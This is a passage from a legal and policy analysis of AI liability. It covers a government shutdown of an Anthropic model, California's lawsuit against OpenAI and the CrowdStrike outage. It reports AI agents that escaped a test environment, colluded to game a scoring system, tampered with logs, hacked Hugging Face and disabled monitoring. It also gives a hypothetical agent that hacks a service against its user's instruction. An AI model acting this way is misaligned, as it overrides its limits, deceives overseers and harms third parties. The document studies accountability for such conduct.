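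A narrower order would have required Anthropic to repair the filter by a deadline or suspend Fable 5 until it had. According to Sacks, officials asked for roughly that before they sent the letter. Export law offered no obvious way to require it, because a license controls who may receive a product and does not directly set a safety standard for it. Officials used the power they had in an emergency, which is an argument for giving them a more suitable one.

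The lack of a prior hearing is easier to defend, since American law has long allowed officials to act first in an emergency. But the order lacked the usual protections afterwards. An SEC order suspending trading in a share expires after ten business days, and a company whose driverless cars California suspends can get a hearing within weeks. The letter to Anthropic had no expiry date and set no hearing. It included instructions for applying for a license from the department that had imposed the ban.

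There was also no published standard for when a weakness was serious enough to justify a ban. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, but other companies would find it hard to measure their models against a bar set by one company's product. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests are correct, the Amazon method would score low on the first measure. The system could make disputes more precise, but the companies are writing it themselves, and the government would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

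The lack of a published standard was more damaging because the government's motives were already under suspicion. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether it was.

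On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for much the same in an essay a few days earlier, proposing that the power be tied to third-party assessments and include protection against political favoritism. The company had an interest in describing the order as arbitrary, but its support for such a process predates the order.

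### From a voluntary framework to government approval

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose those partners together.

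Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" this order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The complaint is odd because the agencies had not yet designed the framework and participation was supposed to be voluntary. Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while Axios heard only that the government had not objected.

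The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or permitting requirement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the ban on Anthropic's models a stark contradiction of that promise. The contradiction is less clear in law, because the promise limits only what that section authorizes. Another section preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, and the Commerce Department claimed to be using one of them. This distinction will do little to reassure a developer that loses its best model to a license requirement.

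Officials soon asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit a release too. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) says the request answered the question of whether the government was singling out Anthropic. The request weakens that suspicion but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic received a legal order rather than a request.

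A rough calculation shows why a company might treat a request as a requirement. OpenAI waited 12 days, while Anthropic's public model was offline for about 19. If every lost day costs the same, a company should wait whenever it thinks the chance of a forced shutdown is above 12 in 19, or 63%. But a day lost after launch probably costs more, because customers have begun to depend on the model. If it costs three times as much, the threshold falls to 12 in 57, or 21%. The government can therefore get companies to wait without issuing another letter, as long as they believe it might issue one.

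Kessler encouraged that belief. Asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway, S&P Global reported. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. The foundation and the Center for American Progress come from different political camps, which makes their agreement more persuasive.

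Arguably, this is not licensing, because no rule forbids developers to release a model without permission. Just Security argued that the president could not have created such a rule by executive order without statutory authority, and that courts would have blocked the attempt. That is a good reason to doubt the system's legality, but it also helps explain why the system is informal. If the government refuses a company a license, the company can appeal and a judge can examine the government's reasons, but OpenAI had no decision to appeal because it had agreed to a request.

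The framework's secrecy makes an appeal even harder. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so the public does not know what a model must do to pass. The center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. It mentions the AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt.

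## California's lawsuit over the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The June order against Anthropic concerned models that customers were already using. In July 2026, agents running on unreleased OpenAI models got out of an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face found the agents and shut them out. California sued OpenAI four months later.

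### Who noticed the attack, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, without the safeguards that normally block such behavior. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were nonetheless in unauthorized contact between July 7 and 13, and that they worked together for days to make the test's scoring system accept cheating. Hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

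| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9, 02:28 UTC | First recorded action of the intrusion |
| July 13, 14:14 UTC | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face's security team cut off access |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face tells the public |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 4 | State attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| September | California subpoenas OpenAI |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

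The exact times come from Hugging Face's technical report, as summarized in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They total about 108 hours, or four and a half days, while California says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. The longer figure may include preparation, since most of the recorded activity fell within a single day.

Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reproduces the company's first announcement, which said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company reported the attack to law enforcement, though it gives no date, and that serious alerts will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. July 11 and 12 were a weekend, so slow alerts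 may have delayed the company's response.

OpenAI controlled the computers running the agents and could have stopped them there, but it says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

### Whether an official could have ordered a halt

No official appears to have known about the attack while it was happening. If California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had known on July 9, he could have asked a judge for a temporary restraining order under the same laws he later used to sue. OpenAI could have complied by shutting down the test. But Bonta would first have had to show that the agents belonged to OpenAI, when OpenAI itself had not noticed.

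No agency had clear power to halt an AI test without going to court, though a bill introduced after the incident would create such a power. The export controls used against Anthropic restrict who may receive a technology, so they were poorly suited to stopping a test that OpenAI was running on its own computers.

The first official response was a letter on August 4, 22 days after the last recorded action. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the letter as a call for OpenAI to stop the tests immediately until it could show that they were safe, but OpenAI could lawfully have refused.

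Bonta also had some influence over OpenAI through an agreement he signed in 2025, when he cleared its corporate restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, says the agreement bound the company to security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety. The committee can act only on what OpenAI's staff know and tell it.

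### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

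The law can apply to a test of an unreleased model, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, whether or not the public has access. But it counts only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage;
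- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the last category could cover it. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to deceive the scoring system. OpenAI was measuring hacking, so the exception for deception tests probably does not apply. But the state would also have to show that the behavior revealed a greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could answer that cheating on a test is weak evidence that the agents might do something as harmful as killing 50 people.

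A later discovery fits the definition better. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Even a clear duty to report would not have helped Hugging Face. If OpenAI had discovered the attack on the day it ended, its report would have been due on July 28, 19 days after the attack began. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company with poor monitoring also has longer to report. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services stop a test. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation against the largest developers, and only the attorney general can seek them.

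### What California has to prove

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to end a condition that harms or endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly developed dangerous models without enough protection.

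The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) had made a similar point in the states' August letter, which said OpenAI never confirmed that its test environment was isolated. OpenAI could argue that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw, but this defense is weak because the test was meant to show whether the models could hack. Courts generally do not require a company to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen.

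The deception claim is probably the easier one to prove. Bonta must show that OpenAI's public statements were likely to mislead people, but does not have to show that they caused the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. If it said so explicitly, its failure to notice the attack for days is strong evidence against it. If it only described its aims, a court may find the statements too vague to be misleading.

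The nuisance claim requires more evidence about what OpenAI knew. In *People v. ConAgra*, a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had known of the hazard they helped to create, and that their conduct was a substantial factor in causing it. The complaint says OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew about the danger, but if it missed them, it may only have been careless. OpenAI's internal messages could show which happened, but the complaint says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. Now that Bonta has sued, he can ask a judge to compel the company to hand over more.

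A public nuisance must also affect the public, and Hugging Face is one company, so the state argues that the attack was part of a pattern. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other targets named in the complaint, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, and reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems.

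Causation is harder to establish for some alleged failings than for others. Proper isolation would have kept the agents off the internet, so any failure to isolate them is plainly a cause of the whole attack. Better monitoring might not have prevented the first break-in, but it could have ended the attack days earlier. OpenAI might also point to the victims' security, since Fortune (2026) reported that the agents launched the main attack through an access point that another company's customer had left unsecured. Such carelessness would not excuse OpenAI if it was foreseeable, but it raises the problem of harm that passes through several companies' systems.

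### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

Bonta wants an injunction and an order that OpenAI give up profits from the practices. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta also wants the company to repay money that people and organizations lost and to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation.

The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum is $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If each misled customer is one, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted large numbers of violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

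Hugging Face may get nothing from the suit. Restitution under the Unfair Competition Law normally returns money that the defendant took from the victim, and OpenAI never received what Hugging Face spent on the cleanup. Hugging Face would probably have to file its own lawsuit to recover those costs. California's general rule against recovering purely financial losses could block an ordinary negligence claim unless Hugging Face had a special relationship with OpenAI.

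OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It points out that it has published technical and independent reports since the attack, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps could weaken the case for an injunction, since a court may see less need to order what a company is already doing. But the state can answer that the October report about disabled monitoring came after the attack.

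The objection about being singled out has some truth to it. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. But showing that other companies have the same failing is not in itself a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may have been too slow to adopt a precaution.

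Unlike Bonta, nonprofits and other private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest group sued over the attack on September 29. If the group relies on that law, it may have to meet the same requirement.

### Who answers for an AI agent

None of these suits names an AI agent as a defendant. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot appear in court or own money to pay a judgment. Nor is it an agent in the legal sense, which means a person who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its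 own wrong advice, and made the airline pay.

Employer liability is a closer comparison. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it supervised them carefully and forbade what they did. Suppose a security firm tells an employee to pass a hacking exam, and the employee breaks into another company to steal the answers. The firm could argue that cheating defeated the purpose of the exam and served only the employee. But California courts interpret the scope of employment broadly and ask whether the wrong was a foreseeable outgrowth of the job. If the employee was hired to hack, hacking the wrong target would often meet that test.

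The comparison between AI agents and employees fails because an employer's liability depends on the employee having done something wrong, which usually involves carelessness or intent. Courts have no settled way to decide whether a program was careless. They could ask whether a human who did the same thing would be liable, but that would be a substantial change in the law, which a legislature might be better placed to make. Unlike an employee, an AI agent also has no job or savings to lose, so liability can deter only the company.

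California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm a plaintiff alleges. They can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what they would do. The two arguments rely on much of the same evidence, so judges will have to distinguish the barred one from the permitted one.

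AB 316 leaves the plaintiff's burden of proof in place, so in a negligence case the plaintiff must still show what the company should have done differently. OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, which makes this easier to show than if one company had built them and another had deployed them.

### Negligence or strict liability

Strict liability would spare plaintiffs that task, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose it on AI developers. Courts have been slow to extend it to new activities. State attorneys general are still testing whether courts will accept such claims. Florida's June suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT includes claims for negligence and strict liability, according to the National Law Review (2026).

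Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues the opposite in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A negligence suit usually depends on whether the company failed to take some identifiable precaution. Weil argues that this test misses much of the danger, because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe. A company can take every known precaution, still impose a serious risk on others, and owe no damages if the system causes harm.

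Suppose a test is worth $20 million to a company and reasonable precautions cost $5 million. Even with the precautions, the test has a 1% chance of causing $3 billion in harm to outsiders, an expected loss of $30 million. Under negligence, the careful company expects to gain $15 million and runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $15 million and calls the test off, which is better for society. A court could in theory reach the same result by calling the decision to run the test negligent, but courts rarely apply negligence to a company's choice of activity.

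Weil also wants punitive damages to cover the risk of catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. If a failure does $10 million of damage but had a one in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, a court would add $100 million. The arithmetic is sound, but a jury would have little evidence for choosing between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and that choice would change the added damages a hundredfold.

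Under the usual American standard, an activity is subject to strict liability only if it is uncommon and carries a high risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Ordinary chatbot use would be too common to qualify. Testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its safeguards off is much rarer, so strict liability limited to such tests is more plausible than strict liability for AI in general. But the standard usually concerns physical harm, and stolen data may not qualify.

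OpenAI's public defense is that every major laboratory has the same problem. This unintentionally supports Weil's argument, because if it is true, reasonable care may not be enough to prevent these attacks. California instead argues that OpenAI left out obvious safeguards. If that is right, ordinary negligence law would be enough to hold the company liable.

The main practical objection to strict liability for harm during testing is that companies might test less and then release models whose abilities they do not understand. Extending strict liability to harm after release would reduce that temptation, because a company that skipped testing would still have to pay for harm the model caused later.

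## The CrowdStrike outage and European product law: who pays when a failure passes through many companies

OpenAI built its agents and ran them on computers it controlled, so California had one obvious company to sue. When a security program from the US company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world on July 19, 2024, the losses spread from CrowdStrike's customers to people who had never heard of the company. So far, CrowdStrike has not had to pay damages in the main lawsuits. A new European directive makes software companies easier to sue, though mostly for injuries and damaged property.

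### Seventy-eight minutes to withdraw, days to repair

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, monitors business computers for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it small files describing new threats. At 04:09 UTC that day, CrowdStrike sent a file that called for 21 pieces of input when the installed software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have accessed. Because Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checker for such files had let this one through.

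CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Microsoft estimated that the file affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected computers crashed again whenever they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines' chief executive said its staff had to reset 40,000 servers. If each reset took 15 minutes, that would be 10,000 hours of work, or 50 hours each for 200 technicians.

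A faster kill switch would have spared some computers, but it would not have repaired those that had already crashed. Releasing the file in stages would have helped much more. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected computers first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. Like Citigroup's limit on the size of a trade, a staged release caps the damage before anyone has noticed a fault. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for these files after the outage.

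No regulator could have done much in 78 minutes. Four days after the outage began, the US Department of Transportation opened an investigation into how Delta treated its passengers. It closed the investigation in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 19, 2024, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike sends out the faulty file |
| July 19, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
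| July 23 | US officials open an investigation of Delta |
| July 29 | About 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon are online |
| October 25 | Delta sues CrowdStrike |
| May 16, 2025 | A judge lets Delta's gross negligence claim go ahead |
| June 18, 2025 | A judge dismisses the passengers' suit |
| May 20, 2026 | An appeals court upholds that dismissal |

### What became of the lawsuits

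Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the disruption lasted well into the following week, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The airline says the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, though it saved $50 million on fuel, Gizmodo reported.

In Delta's suit in Georgia, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that the airline could try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She noted Delta's allegation that testing the file on a single computer would have exposed the error. Delta can also argue that CrowdStrike trespassed on its computers, though CrowdStrike replies that their contract allowed it to update them.

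Accounts differ on which other claims survived. ch-aviation reported that the case could proceed except for two claims that Delta had withdrawn. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes a much narrower case, without the fraud and product liability claims. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in a securities filing for the quarter to April 2026 that the judge had partly granted its motion to dismiss and that the two sides were still gathering evidence.

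Even if Delta proves gross negligence, it will have to show how much of its loss CrowdStrike caused. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the slow recovery on Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of help. If Delta's net loss of $500 million built up evenly over five days, and a well-prepared airline would have recovered in two, then by their argument CrowdStrike caused $200 million of the loss and Delta caused the rest.

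Passengers sued CrowdStrike in Texas for what they had spent on new flights, hotels and car rides. The federal Airline Deregulation Act bars claims under state law that relate to airline services, and the judge ruled that it barred theirs, even though CrowdStrike is a software supplier. CrowdStrike said in a statement that Congress wanted to spare airlines from having to follow different rules in different states. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal without giving reasons in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). In June the passengers asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Chiem's *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (2026). Some may do better against Delta, which has to face a separate class action over refunds.

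Shareholders accused CrowdStrike of misleading them about how well it tested its software. A federal judge dismissed their suit in January 2026 because they had not shown an intent to deceive. Courts then dismissed seven related suits against the company's directors and officers in March and April.

### Contract caps and the economic loss rule

The passengers lost because of a law specific to airlines. Two more general rules protect software suppliers from most other claims.

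The first is the liability cap, a contract term that limits what a supplier owes if its product fails. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta either to lose the case or to recover a few million dollars at most, according to 2LT. If the cap is $5 million and the loss is $500 million, Delta bears 99% of the loss. Such caps are standard in the industry. The cybersecurity specialist Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management that they can leave a customer with a "nominal victory" that costs more than it brings in. Delta has a strong reason to allege gross negligence, because Georgia courts generally do not let a company use a contract to escape liability for it.

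Under the economic loss rule, people without a contract usually cannot recover a purely financial loss, one without injury or damaged property, in a negligence suit. An airport café that loses a day's customers because of a delayed flight has no claim against the software company. The Supreme Court of California applied the rule strictly in 2019, in a case about a gas leak near Los Angeles that drove thousands of residents from their homes for months. The court ruled that local businesses that lost much of their trade could not recover those losses from the gas company.

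Judges fear that without this rule, liability would have no natural limit. The airline could sue, and so could the café, its baker and the baker's flour supplier. Caps are also defensible, because an airline knows far better than its software supplier what an hour's outage would cost, and it can buy insurance or keep a backup. A supplier that had to cover every customer's losses would also charge much more.

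But caps weaken the supplier's reason to take care. Suppose an outage would cost 1,000 customers $5 million each, or $5 billion in all. Releasing updates in stages costs the supplier $10 million a year and removes a 1% annual chance of the outage, which saves customers an average of $50 million a year. If damages are capped at $500,000 per customer, staged releases save the supplier an average of only $5 million a year, so a supplier that thinks only about lawsuits will not pay for them.

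Suppliers also worry about their reputation. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value in under two weeks, a far larger loss than any court has imposed, but recovered within a year. Its direct costs have been modest. In the three months to April 2026, the outage cost it $18.1 million after insurance, about 1.3% of its revenue. Its settlement offers to customers were too small to affect its results, and its insurers covered them entirely.

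Customers' own insurance covered some of the rest. Parametrix, which analyzes cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of it. Seven of United Airlines' insurers paid, and United is suing another insurer, Homesite, for the remaining $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reported Homesite's argument that third parties have already fully covered United's losses.

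### Software as a product in European law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The old law left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. It exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

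Liability is strict, but the victim must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product was sold, but it cannot use that defense if the defect came from an update it controlled.

The directive also narrows Matthias's responsibility gap. Under its preamble, a company that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behavior is liable for the harm that behavior causes. The maker of the galloping robot could not escape liability just by showing that the robot had learned to gallop after delivery. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned had removed that defense.

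Software is hard for an outsider to examine, so the directive makes it easier to prove a claim. Suppose an insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the company to present them in an understandable form. The court must presume that the pump was defective in any of these situations:

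- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the pump breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which includes lacking a log that the law requires;
- the overdose came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

Once the defect is established, the court presumes it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

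The directive takes effect through national laws, which some countries were slow to pass. McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026) reported in June that Germany's bill was still before parliament. People generally cannot sue a company directly under a directive, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older law until the new law takes effect. The older rules will also matter for years for products already sold. A faulty update in 2027 to a program bought in 2025 would probably fall under the 1985 law unless the update substantially modified the program.

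### Why the directive would not help Delta

If the outage had happened in Europe under the new rules, most of those who lost money would still have no claim. The directive compensates only individuals, so an airline, hospital or bank could not use it. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but excludes purely financial losses, so a stranded passenger could not claim the price of a hotel room. Few people could claim for property or data either, because most of the crashed computers were business machines and the crash usually left the data intact.

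A patient injured because a hospital's computers failed could have a claim, but would have to prove that the crash caused the injury, for example because it delayed an urgent operation. CrowdStrike could not rely on the cap in its contract with the hospital, because the directive does not let contracts or national law limit what a company owes an injured person.

There are sensible reasons to treat patients and airlines differently. A patient cannot negotiate with the hospital's software supplier, while an airline can negotiate with its own supplier and buy insurance. But the distinction leaves out small firms, which may have no more bargaining power than a consumer.

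A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of them. It covered claims under national law that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it, but it would have left national rules on purely financial loss in place. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

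### When the company most at fault is bankrupt

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes each liable for all of it. This matters most when one of them cannot pay, because the injured person can claim the full amount from another.

Suppose faulty products from three companies combine to cause $100 million of injuries. A court assigns 60% of the fault to the first company, 30% to the second and 10% to the third. The first is bankrupt and can pay nothing. Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share, so the victims receive $30 million from the second and $10 million from the third, and bear the remaining $60 million themselves.

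Under joint and several liability, the claimants can collect the full $100 million from either of the solvent companies. How those two then split the cost depends on national law. If the third company pays everything, it can recover at least $30 million from the second. Some legal systems also divide the bankrupt company's share between the solvent ones in proportion to fault, so the second company pays $75 million in total and the third pays $25 million.

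| Rule | Victims receive | 30% company pays | 10% company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $40 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Joint and several, third company bears the missing share | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| Joint and several, solvent companies divide it | $100 million | $75 million | $25 million |

Paying seven times its share is hard on the third company. But the victims had no part in causing the harm, and the company could have checked its partners' finances or required them to carry insurance. Some US states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to defendants with more than half the fault. Here the only such defendant is the bankrupt one, so the victims would recover no more than under several-only liability.

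Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes because someone else contributed to the harm. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the Florida victims the driver's 67% share as well as its own. A company that builds a small software firm's code into its product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm, but the injured person can still sue either one.

### When nobody can tell which agent caused the harm

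The example assumed that a court could work out the percentages, which may be impossible when AI agents from different companies work together. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, Srinivasan describes an agent that receives a request, divides it into tasks and passes them to specialist agents built by other companies. The first agent selects the other agents as it works, so no person has approved the combination. If nobody records what each agent sent the next, a victim has almost no way of showing which one caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the blame. Srinivasan adds that California's AB 316, which bars companies from blaming an AI's autonomy, does not specify which company it binds when several companies' agents interact.

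IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) sets out the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials convened by Singapore's technology regulator. They considered a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs her personal details, but the cloud service that stores them is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to check with her before doing anything sensitive, but it concludes she is asleep and hacks into the service. This exposes other customers' documents, and thieves use some of them to steal identities.

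The group accepted that the model's developer, the company that built the agent, the supplier of its browser tool and Alice might all have taken reasonable care. If so, the victims would lose a negligence suit even with perfect records. The agent's written reasoning would help explain the decision, but the group noted that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Most members still thought existing law could handle many cases involving agents. They were more worried about the cost and difficulty of proof, especially for consumers.

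American courts have an older answer to uncertain causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye. He could not show which hunter had fired it, so the Supreme Court of California held each one liable unless he could prove that his shot had not caused the injury. That was fair because both had been careless, but with AI agents, a victim may be unable to show that any of the companies was careless.

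The directive's presumptions may not be enough either. If three agents are equally likely to have been the defective one, the chance for each is one in three, which a court may not regard as likely. A company is liable for a defective component that it agreed to connect to its product, but merely making a connection possible does not count as agreement. If an agent picks its partners from an open directory, its developer could reasonably argue that it never agreed to any of them.

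Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity for each agent. The directive would reinforce such a rule in Europe, because courts would presume a company's product defective if the company left out a required log. The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, and not until December 2027 at the earliest. An investigator could learn from logs that three systems each switched on 300 megawatts at once, as in the earlier blackout example, but not which of the three should have waited.

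### Ways to pay when the cause is unknown

Market-share liability divides the cost according to sales. The Supreme Court of California adopted it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters later developed cancer, and many could not find out which of roughly 200 manufacturers had made the pills. The court let them recover from each manufacturer they sued in proportion to its market share. If a company with 20% of the market pays 20% of every claim, it pays over time for about as much harm as it caused.

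Dividing claims by market share works only if the products are equally dangerous. The manufacturers sold the same drug, but AI agents differ in how often they cause accidents. Suppose one company's agents do 60% of all tasks and cause one accident per million tasks, while a rival's do 40% and cause nine per million. The safer company would cause only about 14% of the accidents but pay 60% of the claims because of its larger market share.

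*Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, proposes collective liability for interconnected systems when a court cannot trace harm to any single system or person. The companies in a defined group would finance a fund that pays the victims. This suits the blackout example well because a court would not have to find a culprit.

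Deciding who belongs to the group is difficult. A narrow definition may leave out a new kind of agent, while a broad one would make a company that produces a calendar assistant help pay for a blackout. Officials would also have to decide who belongs before the harm occurred, even though agents might not choose their partners until they are already working. The proposal seems best suited to settings where the participants are known, such as an electricity market that every system must register to join.

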